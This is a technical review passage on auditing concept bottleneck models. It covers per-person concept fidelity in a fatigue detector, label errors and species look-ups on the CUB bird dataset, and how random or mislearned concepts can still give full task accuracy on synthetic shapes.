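*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotional responses to sound, measures each listener's noise floor by shuffling that listener's labels 200 times and repeating the whole analysis each time. It then compares the real score with the shuffled scores rather than with zero. For fatigue data, shuffling individual windows would destroy their order in time and make the floor look too low. A fairer comparison would treat the second half of a longer alert recording as "fatigued" and compute fidelity as usual. Any resulting score must come from drift or noise.

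It would also help to know whether a person gets a similar score twice. The usual check is split-half reliability, which involves computing the score on two halves of each person's data and correlating the results across people. *Cross-Subject Priors for Maximum a Posteriori Estimation of Latent Structure Influence Models* (2026) reports this reliability for summaries of individual brain activity during imagined hand movements, and some of the values were only 0.19 to 0.45.

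The fatigue study doesn't report split-half reliability, but its published numbers allow a rough estimate. Fidelity has a standard deviation of 0.13 across people. If the errors of the four concepts are unrelated, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.076 with independent windows, or 0.106 with overlapping ones. The share of the variance that sampling error doesn't explain gives a reliability of about 0.66 with independent windows and 0.34 with overlapping ones.

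A score's expected correlation with an independent measurement is at most the square root of the score's reliability. That limit is 0.81 or 0.58 here, and the reported correlation of 0.843 is higher than both. The uncertainty is large, but chance variation that affects both measures would produce this pattern. If a person's 31 windows happen to be easy to separate, fidelity and accuracy both rise. The correlation would probably be lower on new windows from the same people.

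### When a concept runs backwards

In the simplified case, fidelity can also be badly misleading when a concept reverses. If a concept that normally rises with fatigue has a correlation of −0.6 in the person being tested, its fidelity is still 0.6, which corresponds to a best accuracy of 77%. But the head still applies the usual direction, so it would be right only 23% of the time.

A signed score would catch this:

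Φ±(s) = ¼(d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + d₃r₃ + d₄r₄)

Each d is +1 if the concept rises with fatigue in the people used for training, and −1 if it falls. The auditor has to determine the directions separately for each trained model, because a concept can switch direction from one training run to the next. Suppose the directions for four concepts are +1, −1, −1 and +1. A person with correlations of 0.6, −0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 has an original score and a signed score of 0.40. If all four of the person's correlations had the opposite sign, the original score would still be 0.40, but the signed score would be −0.40.

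The signed version also removes the noise floor on average. An unrelated concept is as likely to correlate positively as negatively, so its expected score is zero however much the signal drifts, though individual scores would still be noisy.

Mixed directions among the concepts may explain why P002 has near-average fidelity but an accuracy of 58%. If two concepts followed the usual direction and two followed the opposite direction, all with a strength of 0.39, fidelity would be 0.39 and the signed score would be zero. The published results aren't enough to confirm this. P002's first rule moves in the opposite direction from most people's, but so does P016's, and the detector is right 81.4% of the time for P016.

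Averaging can hide errors even when the signs are kept, because a reversed concept can cancel a working one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, describe the same problem with confidence scores. They simulated a classifier that was overconfident on one group of inputs, underconfident on another and well calibrated on a third group. Its confidence looked almost perfectly calibrated across all the inputs combined. They address this by estimating the signed error separately for each region of the input space. For the fatigue detector, the equivalent is to report all four signed correlations for each person and use the average only as a summary.

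### Using the task labels twice

A corrected score would still compare concepts with the task label, because nobody labelled the concepts themselves. The main evidence for the name "oculomotor dynamics" is that concept's correlation of 0.43 with gaze acceleration.

Even this could be a by-product of fatigue. Suppose gaze acceleration correlates at 0.5 with the fatigue label. The concept correlates at 0.86 with the label, so we would expect it to correlate with acceleration at 0.86 × 0.5, or 0.43, even if it carried no information about acceleration beyond what the label gives. The paper doesn't report the correlation between acceleration and the label, so this remains possible. A simple check would be to use only the alert windows, where the label doesn't vary. If the concept still correlated with gaze acceleration there, its name would have better support.

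Fidelity also gives oculomotor dynamics the same weight as the other three concepts, although removing it raised accuracy by 1.3 points. A person's fidelity score could therefore rise or fall because of a concept that makes no difference to the prediction. Weighting each correlation by how much the head relies on the concept would fix this, but it would also make fidelity track accuracy even more closely.

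The method uses the labels a second time to compute the personal baseline from alert windows, which also count towards the score. The paper describes the method as using no test labels, apparently because the labels didn't affect the model's weights.

Subtracting one constant from a feature and dividing by another can't change that feature's correlation with the label. The risk comes from the wider spread of values in the windows that weren't used to compute the baseline. For pure noise, the 1.3-fold difference in average squared values is small for one feature but accumulates across many. A classifier that summed the squared values of independent noise features could tell the two classes apart about 66% of the time with 20 features and about 80% of the time with 90.

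The real features overlap heavily, so 20 is probably a better guide than 90. The artefact probably explains little of the detector's performance, because it would help with almost everyone, yet the detector does little better than guessing for at least four people. Ruling it out still requires computing the baseline from some alert windows and scoring the detector on others.

### What accuracy can't show

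The best argument for the audit is that it helps with diagnosis, because the detector can be equally accurate for two people for different reasons, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. Suppose the detector is right 55% of the time for both. For one person, all four concepts have correlations near zero, which suggests a general problem, such as the person never becoming tired. For the other, the two eye concepts follow the label as usual, but the near-infrared and multimodal concepts correlate with it in the opposite direction from usual. That points to the head sensor, or to someone whose blood oxygen responds to fatigue in an unusual way.

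People seem to differ in which methods work best for them. *Subject-Level Heterogeneity in EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (Vasques, Barbaste and Oullier, 2026) compared more than a thousand ways of classifying imagined hand movements in 52 people, and found that 42 different methods were best for at least one person. But with so many candidates, many of them must have come first by luck. Using the best overall method for everyone still gave 94.2% of the accuracy of using each person's best method. In a second dataset of 109 people, the figure was 81.8%, which leaves more room for real differences.

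With 31 windows, the audit can detect only large failures. The standard error of one correlation is about 0.15, or 0.21 after allowing for the overlap between windows, so a drop from 0.5 to 0.3 in one concept could easily be chance, though a reversal from 0.5 to −0.5 would be hard to miss.

### A test of added value

To test whether fidelity adds anything to accuracy as a predictor, researchers would need labelled data from two occasions. They would compute both measures on the first and only accuracy on the second. They would then predict the later accuracy from the early accuracy alone, and again with fidelity added, for people whose data they hadn't used to fit the predictions. If fidelity is useful, adding it should improve the prediction.

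The researchers could use the beginning of each of the two Essex recordings to predict accuracy at the end. Splitting each session in half wouldn't work, because the first half contains only alert data. A second session on another day would be a harder and more realistic test, because the sensors would have to be reattached.

Data from prosthetic arms shows how much error can change between occasions. *Surface EMG Statistical and Performance Analysis of Targeted-Muscle-Reinnervated (TMR) Transhumeral Prosthesis Users* (Wang, Hargrove and colleagues, 2022) analysed muscle signals from five people who recalibrated their arms repeatedly over six to eight weeks. Four measures of how well the signals separated the movements explained 54% to 89% of the variation in error within the same calibration. But when the researchers tested a classifier on a different calibration, its average error rose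 from 6–8% to 41–45%. In the recordings made at home, the person with the lowest error within a calibration, 4.8%, had the highest error between calibrations, 58.2%.

Some studies have predicted later performance from early data. *Fast Recognition of BCI-Inefficient Users Using Physiological Features from EEG Signals* computed an index from the first five times that stroke patients imagined moving their weaker hand. The index correlated at −0.732 with accuracy on the 70 trials that followed. The two scores come from different trials, but the correlation alone doesn't show whether the index would predict later accuracy better than early accuracy does. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Fully Automatic Co-Adaptive Motor Imagery-Based Brain Computer Interface* applied a prediction model from an earlier study to new people, using a different procedure. The brain measure underlying the model correlated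 at 0.53 with their performance, which is lower than 0.843 but better evidence of prediction.

*A Multi-Variate Approach to Predicting Myoelectric Control Usability*, a study of control by muscle signals, comes closest to the full test. It compared 32 measures of the training data with six aspects of how well people later controlled the system in real time. Classification accuracy on the training data was a poor predictor. The best single predictor of throughput, which combines speed and precision, was a measure called feature efficiency, but two other measures together predicted throughput much better. At least in this setting, a score computed from early labelled data can add predictive information beyond early accuracy.

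*The Influence of Training With Visual Biofeedback* (Nawfel, Englehart and Scheme, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, gives reasons for caution. In the study, 12 people learned to steer a cursor with their forearm muscles under five training methods. The best combination of three measures explained 82.9% of the variation in throughput among people left out of the fitting, but it was chosen from about 5,000 possible combinations. The measure most closely related to throughput was also different for each training method. Two of the methods produced training data with lower accuracy and less separation between movements, yet real-time control generally didn't suffer.

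It may not be hard to find a better predictor of control than early accuracy. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* describes the link between early accuracy and real-time myoelectric control as weak, though it also cites an experiment that found a clearer relationship when the models differed widely in quality. For brain-computer interfaces, *Predicting Mental Imagery-Based BCI Performance from Personality, Cognitive Profile and Neurophysiological Patterns* noted in 2015 that, with one exception, nobody had shown that first-session performance was representative of long-term control. Performance can change after the first session because the novelty wears off, the electrodes shift and the signals change.

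Unlike the muscle measures, concept fidelity already has a fixed formula, so a new study could test it without searching through thousands of combinations. The study would need many more than 18 people, however. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between fidelity and later accuracy, after controlling for early accuracy, would take about 85 people for an 80% chance of success.

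## Bird attributes: when the reference labels are wrong

The fatigue study had no concept labels to audit against, but even when labels exist, they can be wrong. The clearest case is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that is the standard visual test for concept bottleneck models. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, showed that a model can get near-perfect concept accuracy on these photographs without detecting the attributes it reports.

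### Two sets of labels for the same birds

Each photograph comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", filled in by a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy. For example, some workers called a species' belly red, while others called the same species' belly rufous, a reddish brown.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" took a majority vote within each species to reduce the noise in the workers' labels. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow got the label "black wings". The paper then kept the 112 attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote, and most later work uses these labels.

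Every image therefore has two possible labels for each attribute: the class-level label, shared by all images of the species, and the per-image label that the worker gave to that photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. They can disagree because the relevant part is out of sight, such as legs behind a branch, because the bird differs from most of its species due to its sex or age, or because the worker made a mistake, such as describing the tail in a photograph that shows only the head.

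In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute as present but the class-level label is "absent". This is partly because most labels are "absent". The "present" labels are not very reliable either. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) checked 17 attributes and found that the per-image label matched a class-level label of "present" only 57.5% of the time.

### Why a species look-up gets a perfect score

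Most photographs of black terns in CUB show black underparts, but some show white ones, as Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. If a test set has seven terns with black underparts and three with white, the majority vote labels all ten "black underparts".

| Detector | Accuracy against class-level labels | Accuracy against the photographs |
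|---|---|---|
| Reports the colour it sees | 7 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| Recognises the species and looks up its colour | 10 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |

An auditor with only the class-level labels would choose the wrong detector. The same thing happens across the whole dataset, where a detector that reported exactly what the workers saw would score about 82% on concept accuracy, while one that recognised every species and looked up its attributes would score 100%.

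Random label errors would do less harm. If a share e of the labels were wrong at random, a detector with a true accuracy of a would have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e at 0.18, a perfect detector would score 82% and a detector with a true accuracy of 90% would score about 76%. The gap between them would shrink, but the better detector would still score higher. Class-level errors, however, follow the species, so a detector can learn them. Saralajew and colleagues measured a concept accuracy of about 95% for two common models trained and tested on class-level labels, and about 80% when training and testing both used per-image labels. A score of 95% on CUB is therefore a reason to suspect that the detector has learned the label errors.

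Even 82% is less impressive than it sounds. One model that Bader and colleagues tested reported almost none of the attributes they looked for, yet it scored 79.4% on CUB's concepts, because most birds lack most attributes.

Auditing against per-image labels doesn't expose the look-up either. A perfect look-up would score 82% against them. The models trained on class-level labels score 81%, and the same models trained on per-image labels score 80%. Saralajew and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two label sets measure the same attributes, but a look-up would produce the same result.

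The model is supposed to identify the species from the attributes, so any attributes it infers from the species don't explain its identification. Inferring them this way is still reasonable if "black wings" means that the bird has black wings, whether or not they are visible. Birdwatchers do it all the time.

Shin and colleagues found that this ambiguity can also cause errors. In photographs for which a model had predicted every concept correctly, they set the concepts for hidden parts to 0, a common practice when correcting concepts by hand. Species errors rose to more than seven times their original level. The model had learned to treat a 0 for black wings as evidence against a black tern, but here the 0 meant only that the wings were out of sight.

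### What the attributes alone can explain

Saralajew and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to identify the species from the 112 per-image attribute labels alone, without the photograph. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, against 0.5% for guessing, and this 37.5% is the concept-only reference accuracy. Common concept models do much better. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists 69.9% and 70.4% for two standard versions, and 74.1% for one that uses AI-made concepts instead of the human labels.

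The gap is suspicious, but Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that 37.5% is not an upper limit. A good detector wouldn't repeat the workers' mistakes, and it could pick up differences of degree that a yes-or-no label leaves out. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species. With class-level labels, the same attributes identify the species almost perfectly. When Shin and colleagues replaced all of a model's concept activations with the correct values, its species errors fell to zero. So the 37.5% mostly reflects how little information about the species one worker's labels for one photograph contain.

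### Where the rest of the accuracy comes from

One possible source is information that reaches the prediction without passing through the concept activations. Saralajew and colleagues tested for this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the species from a trained model's activations alone. If the model is more accurate than the probe, it may be using information outside those activations.

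They compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers. The user sees a single activation for each concept, but the final prediction uses the whole list.

| Model | Training labels | Species accuracy (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 7.2 |
| Concept embedding | Per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 15.3 |
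| Ordinary bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 1.0 |

A probe that used the full lists reached 75.0% and 68.6% for the concept embedding model, so the lists contained most or all of the missing information. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) also found leakage in these models, using measures from information theory, in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. The small gaps for the ordinary bottleneck are harder to interpret and may only reflect differences in how the researchers trained the probe and the model.

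Rounding activations to 0 or 1 is a common remedy for leakage because it removes any information in the decimals, but it doesn't help against a species look-up. With class-level labels, rounding lowered the probe's accuracy for the concept embedding model by only 0.1 points, since 112 yes-or-no values are enough to identify a species.

The activations already contain most of the species information in the table, so the researchers next examined how it gets there. They built a series of detectors that differed in how much of the image they could use for each concept. One could use the whole photograph, while the others could use only small square patches and took the best match among them as the activation. The researchers trained all of the detectors on class-level concept labels, without the species labels.

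| Area available for each concept | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy of a probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8 | 72 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 43 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 16 |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch might cover a beak but not the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information comes from outside the local patch. But some of the fall occurs because a small patch also hides real evidence, such as the shape of a wing. The 9-pixel detector's concept accuracy is lower than the 79.4% of the model that detected almost nothing. The whole-image detector also uses a different type of network, which may account for part of its lead.

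Training on the species labels as well made the concepts much worse. For the 33-pixel detector, it raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

The researchers chose the 33-pixel detector without species training as their "fully constrained" model, and describe its 43% as close to the 37.5% reference. The match is loose, since the same design trained on per-image labels gets only 25%. Measured against those labels, the detector comes last on concept accuracy (74.8%, against about 80% for the two common models) but first on AUROC (0.70, against 0.67 for the concept embedding model and 0.64 for the ordinary bottleneck).

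### Is the detector looking at the right part?

Labels alone can't show what a detector responds to, but CUB also records where 15 body parts are in each photograph. The constrained model takes each activation from a single patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether that patch was near the right part. They counted a hit if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the part. They tested only attributes that the model had correctly detected as present and whose body part was visible.

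| Part of the bird | Hit rate, class-level training | Hit rate, per-image training |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When trained on class-level labels, the model mostly used the bird's head to detect attributes of the body, wings and tail. The head is often the easiest way to recognise a species, and once the model has identified the species, it can get every class-level label right. So even a detector limited to small patches can learn to infer attributes from the species.

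Per-image training helped with bodies and wings. The results for tails and legs were no better than chance under either kind of training, since a patch chosen at random would score a hit up to about one time in ten. A stricter test used attributes that occur on several parts, such as a colour, and checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to another. It was closer to the right part 51.9% of the time with class-level training and 56.9% with per-image training, compared with 50% by chance.

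This test needs a model that works with patches, but part occlusion works with any model. The researchers blurred the relevant part of the bird and measured how far the concept's activation fell. It fell by an average of 0.437 in the constrained model, but by only 0.034 in the concept embedding model. Yet blurring changed the concept embedding model's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, even though the concepts meant to explain that prediction barely changed.

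The two drops are on different scales. The constrained model's activations are cosine similarities, which measure how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction and run from −1 to 1. The concept embedding model's activations are probabilities between 0 and 1. Dividing each drop by the width of its scale gives 22% for the constrained model and 3.4% for the concept embedding model, but the comparison still isn't fair, because the logistic function that produces the probabilities flattens out near 1. If blurring cut the function's input from 5 to 3, the probability would fall only from 0.993 to 0.953. This flattening could explain some of the concept embedding model's apparent insensitivity to blurring.

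It is safer to compare each model with itself. Saralajew and colleagues also blurred random areas and unrelated body parts:

| Average fall in activation | Constrained model | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant part blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Unrelated part blurred | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Random area blurred | 0.082 | 0.017 |

In the concept embedding model, blurring the wrong part had 91% of the effect of blurring the right one. In the constrained model the figure was 65%, which is better but still not good. The results behind the constrained model's average also differed greatly between parts, with a drop of 0.755 when the relevant part was the head and 0.135 when it was any other part.

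### Birds with one attribute changed

Bader and colleagues tested the look-up more directly by using an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of 33 CUB species, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model should predict a yellow crown if it uses the crown in the picture, and a blue one if it looks up the color from the species.

People identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time. Two standard concept bottleneck models, both with about 97% concept accuracy on CUB, detected it 40.8% and 34.3% of the time. These models also predicted the old attribute in 48.4% and 46.0% of cases, although it was no longer in the picture. The best concept model on the new attribute, a concept embedding model, detected it 45.7% of the time.

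Training on per-image labels solved only part of the problem. In the better of the two standard models, reports of the old attribute fell from 48.4% to 26.4%, but detection of the new one also fell, from 40.8% to 32.8%. The model relied less on the look-up but did not get better at detecting the attribute. The models may have missed some attributes because generated pictures differ from photographs, but that difference doesn't easily explain why they kept reporting attributes that were no longer there.

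### How far to trust the per-image labels

Each per-image label comes from one non-expert, although all of this treats those labels as closer to the truth. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to relabel CUB photographs and give a percentage for each option, such as 70% for a dagger-shaped beak. Most people gave reasonable percentages, but a few gave very poor ones. On average, people were too sure of the options they thought likely. Models had got about half of the photographs wrong, so the photographs were probably harder than usual.

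Saralajew and colleagues call the disagreement between the label sets structural because keeping only the labels that workers marked as "definitely" right discards 45% of the pairs but raises agreement only from 82% to 84%. This argument is weaker if people tend to be overconfident, since some "definitely" labels may then still be wrong. To find out how much of the 18% disagreement is worker error, researchers would need several people to label the same photographs independently.

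Medical labels can have similar problems. In the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used, two readers assessed joint space, but only one recorded the other findings, such as bone spurs. For participants who never showed signs of arthritis in either knee, nobody assessed those other findings, and the dataset records them as absent. If a detector reported a bone spur in one of these knees, an auditor couldn't be sure that the detector was wrong.

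### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. If "scales" isn't on the list, a model that strictly follows its concepts may be unable to recognise a reptile. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The unnamed part of the representation, R, must supply what the concepts leave out:

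I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here I(Y; X | C) is the information that the image X gives about the task label Y once the true concepts C are known. The information about each concept must also stay in a separate component, so that a user can correct one concept without changing the others.

He tested this on CUB with 22 concepts. A model limited to those concepts identified the species 47.6% of the time. A second model, with 500 additional unnamed activations, reached 73.3%, and its AUROC for the named concepts was almost the same (0.937, against 0.939 for the first model). Training added a penalty when the second model named the wrong species despite having the correct concept labels, which encouraged it to use them. As a result, correcting its concepts by hand improved its predictions. On average, 4.3 of the first model's five most important concepts for a species were also among the second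 model's five most important activations. Without the penalty, the average was 2.0.

Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be useful, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. The two positions are compatible. Five hundred unnamed activations make the concepts a less complete explanation without changing what the "black wings" activation means, whereas a species look-up inside that activation does change its meaning. Both cases can produce a high AUROC against class-level labels, so even a model with benign leakage needs an occlusion test or something similar.

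### Looking inside the network

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, take a different approach to what concept accuracy misses. They examine whether the network's filters behind a concept, internal units that each respond to some visual pattern, form an orderly group. They sort the filters into 16 groups by how similarly they respond, then compute two scores.

**Group coherence** measures whether the filters in a group correlate most strongly with the same concept. If a filter's correlation is 0.3 with its group's main concept and 0.5 with its best-matching concept, it contributes 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. **Concept coverage** is the share of a concept's relevant filters that belong to its main group. If "yellow wings" has ten relevant filters and four are in that group, its coverage is 0.4. The integrity score is the square root of average coherence times average coverage,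 so it is high only if both averages are high.

| Model on CUB | Coherence | Coverage | Integrity | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.610 | 0.409 | 0.500 | 90.8 | 65.3 |
| Concept embedding | 0.759 | 0.172 | 0.362 | 91.5 | 68.8 |
| Bottleneck trained for orderly groups | 0.858 | 0.443 | 0.617 | 90.6 | 68.7 |

The ranking by integrity is the exact reverse of the ranking by concept accuracy, although the accuracies differ by less than a point. Huang and colleagues tested whether integrity matters in practice by masking the background of each photograph. Species accuracy fell least for the model with the highest integrity, by a relative 41.5%, against 44.9% for the ordinary bottleneck and 48.5% for the concept embedding model. The pattern is weaker for concept accuracy, which fell by 5.5%, 6.1% and 5.9% respectively. Here the concept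 embedding model did slightly better than the ordinary bottleneck despite having lower integrity.

The integrity score also depends on the concept labels, because it uses them to match each filter to a concept. With class-level labels, a filter that recognises a black tern's head will correlate with "black underparts", and a network that infers attributes from species could in principle still have very orderly filter groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score may reflect such shortcuts and doesn't prove that a concept responds to the right evidence. The score also falls from 0.69 with 8 groups to 0.38 with 64 for the same type of model, and each result comes from a single training run.

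## Synthetic shapes: full task accuracy with wrong concepts

Nobody knows for certain which of the bird labels are right. Computer-drawn shapes avoid this problem because the program that draws a red striped square also records that it is red, striped and square. A June 2026 study used such shapes to test how wrong the concepts in post-hoc concept bottleneck models can be without reducing task accuracy. These models add a concept layer to an already trained network. In one experiment, a model identified every shape correctly using concepts learned from unsuitable images. When the researchers gave it a head that used each concept according to its name, its accuracy fell to 21%.

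### Why random concepts can work

The researchers first tested meaningless concepts, drawing each concept's direction at random instead of learning it from examples. They froze the network and the random concepts and trained only the head, a single linear layer. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts until it approached the original network's. Models with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones.

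This happens because the random concepts can carry the same information as the original activations, just in a different form. Suppose that the activations vary in only two independent ways, z₁ and z₂, and that the network recognises a cat whenever z₂ is greater than z₁. Now add two concepts with meaningless names:

"red" = z₁ + 2z₂

"striped" = 3z₁ − z₂

An image with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2 has a "red" value of 5 and a "striped" value of 1. Solving the two equations for the original numbers gives z₁ = ("red" + 2 × "striped")/7 and z₂ = (3 × "red" − "striped")/7. The rule for cats therefore becomes 2 × "red" > 3 × "striped", which a linear head can easily learn. The new model agrees with the original network on every image, but anyone reading its weights would conclude that cats are red and not striped.

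The general construction has five steps:

1. The frozen network turns an image into a list of d activations, a. Assume that these lists all lie in a flat space of m dimensions, so that a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix.
2. The concept layer multiplies a by a random matrix P with K rows, one per concept, and applies an invertible function σ, such as the logistic function. The concept activations are c = σ(PUz).
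3. Undoing σ gives σ⁻¹(c) = Mz, where M = PU. If K is at least m, then with probability 1 no two values of z give the same result.
4. The head can therefore recover z exactly, using the pseudoinverse of M, and then compute a = Uz.
5. It applies the original network's output layer to a and makes the same prediction as before.

The number of concepts needed depends on m, which can be far smaller than d. Real activations are more likely to lie near a curved surface than in a flat space, but the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for manifolds gives a similar result. Random projections approximately preserve distances on the surface, and the number required grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of d. The head may have to be nonlinear in this case. The researchers also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the activations from the random concepts, and its error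 fell steadily as they added more concepts.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler version of the problem. Many recent models use one linear layer, W₁, to compute the concepts and another, W₂, to make the prediction. Multiplying by W₁ and then by W₂ is the same as multiplying by W₂W₁, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier on the network's activations. Such models still classified photographs into 100 classes with over 85% accuracy when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

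Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear function inside the concept detector so that the two layers can't merge. That may make accuracy depend more on the choice of concepts, but nonlinearity alone can't make a concept match its name, since the construction above works with a nonlinear σ. They also recommend building a second model with irrelevant concepts and comparing the two, which is more useful to an auditor and doesn't require concept labels. If both models are about equally accurate, task accuracy is no evidence that the concepts mean anything.

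They also propose a check on the concept list before training. An image-text model scores how well each concept fits an image. The method converts these scores into shares that add up to 1 and computes their entropy, which is high when the shares are even. With four concepts, equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Low entropy means only a few concepts stand out for each image, though they could still be the wrong ones.

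Meaningless concepts can also work because the training labels reveal the species. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced the concepts in a bird model with phrases such as "bird pizza". The AI system that labels this model's training data looks for a concept only in photographs of the species that concept belongs to, so only photographs of those species can be positive for "bird pizza". The paper gives examples in which the model predicts the right species from one or two random phrases.

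### Ten concepts and 36 kinds of object

To measure how wrong the concepts were, the June 2026 study used Elements, a dataset that Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Explaining Explainability*. Its simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid), which makes ten concepts and 36 possible combinations. The objects also vary in size, brightness and position.

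The researchers trained a small network on images with several objects and then froze it. The new task was to identify the colour, shape and texture of a single object, with each of the 36 combinations as a class. The ten concepts therefore contain all the information the head needs, unlike the per-image bird attributes.

As Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out, the images that teach a post-hoc model its concepts needn't come from the data used to train the network. This is convenient, but it means that the model may learn "striped" from images that look nothing like those in its task. The study compared four sources of concept images, all with correct labels:

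| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those images (%) | Concept accuracy on the task (%) | Task accuracy, trained head (%) | Task accuracy, fixed head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100 | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82 | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 98 | 77 | 100 | 21 |

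The concepts learned from visually different images are 98% accurate on more images of the same kind, so they would pass an audit that used such images. They are only 77% accurate on the task images. A detector that always answered "absent" would be 70% accurate, because every object has exactly three of the ten concepts.

Concepts learned from single objects were 100% accurate, so the frozen network's activations contained all the necessary information. The errors came from the other concept images, which led to the wrong directions. Other networks trained without concepts can represent them poorly. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to read concepts from such networks, the average correlation with the true values was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for concept bottleneck models.

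### A head that can't adapt

The last two columns of the table use the same concepts but different heads. The trained head learns from the model's own concept activations, so it can adapt to their errors. The fixed head uses the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, such as "red, striped and square means red striped square".

Suppose that red, green and blue objects are equally common, and a detector is perfect except that it swaps red and blue. A trained head learns to treat "blue" as red and gets every object right, while a fixed head gets only the green third right. Concept accuracy is 87%, because two of the ten concept predictions are wrong for each red or blue object and none are wrong for green ones. If a person corrected "blue" to "red" in the model with the trained head, a right answer would become wrong.

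The fixed head is therefore the more revealing test. A trained head needs only activations that differ between classes, but a fixed head also needs them to represent the concepts they are named after.

The two measures of concept quality don't always agree. Concepts learned from several objects that share a property are only 70% accurate on the task, no better than always answering "absent", yet the fixed head reaches 99%. The most likely explanation is that a concept learned from images full of red objects needs more red than a single object provides. All the activations then fall below the threshold, but red still scores higher than green or blue, which is enough for a head that compares activations. Lowering the threshold would probably repair these concepts, but it wouldn't repair the ones learned from visually different images, where the fixed head also fails.

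Measuring leakage wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The study's leakage index, which measures how much the trained head relies on information beyond the concepts' meaning, was highest (0.56) for the concepts learned from single objects, which were perfectly accurate. It was lowest (0.41) for those learned from visually different images, which were the least accurate.

The fixed-head test also works on real data if an auditor has both concept labels and task labels. The auditor trains a head on the true concept labels, as in the independent training that Koh and colleagues describe, and then applies it to the model's activations. If the concepts don't fully determine the task label, even a perfect detector will score below 100%, so the auditor should compare the result with the same head's accuracy on the true concept labels.

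None of these tests can separate two concepts that always occur together in the test data. Nicolson and colleagues made a version of Elements in which all triangles were red and nothing else was, and the directions for "red" and "triangle" became almost identical. A detector that responded only to triangles would have perfect accuracy for "red" on this data, and a fixed head would work perfectly too. An auditor needs some red squares or blue triangles to tell the concepts apart.

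### Random and systematic label errors

Task images often lack concept labels, so developers use labels from an AI model instead. The June 2026 study tested three such models on the single-object images. CLIP and DINOv3 score how well an image matches a phrase, while Grounding DINO detects objects that fit a description. For comparison, the researchers also flipped 25% of the true labels at random.

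| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task (%) | Task accuracy, trained head (%) | Task accuracy, fixed head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The detector trained on randomly flipped labels agrees with only 75% of those labels, but with 98% of the true ones. The researchers explain this with a condition on the gradient, which tells the training process how to change each weight. Training stops when no small change would fit the labels better. A detector trained on faulty labels is also the best fit to the true labels if, for every activation f in the frozen network,

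average of (label used − true label) × f = 0

The difference in brackets is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label. The condition therefore holds if the errors have no systematic relationship with anything the network represents. Suppose instead that an AI model labels every picture of water "boat", whether or not it contains a boat. The false alarms then coincide with the activations for water, so the detector fits the labels better by responding to water.

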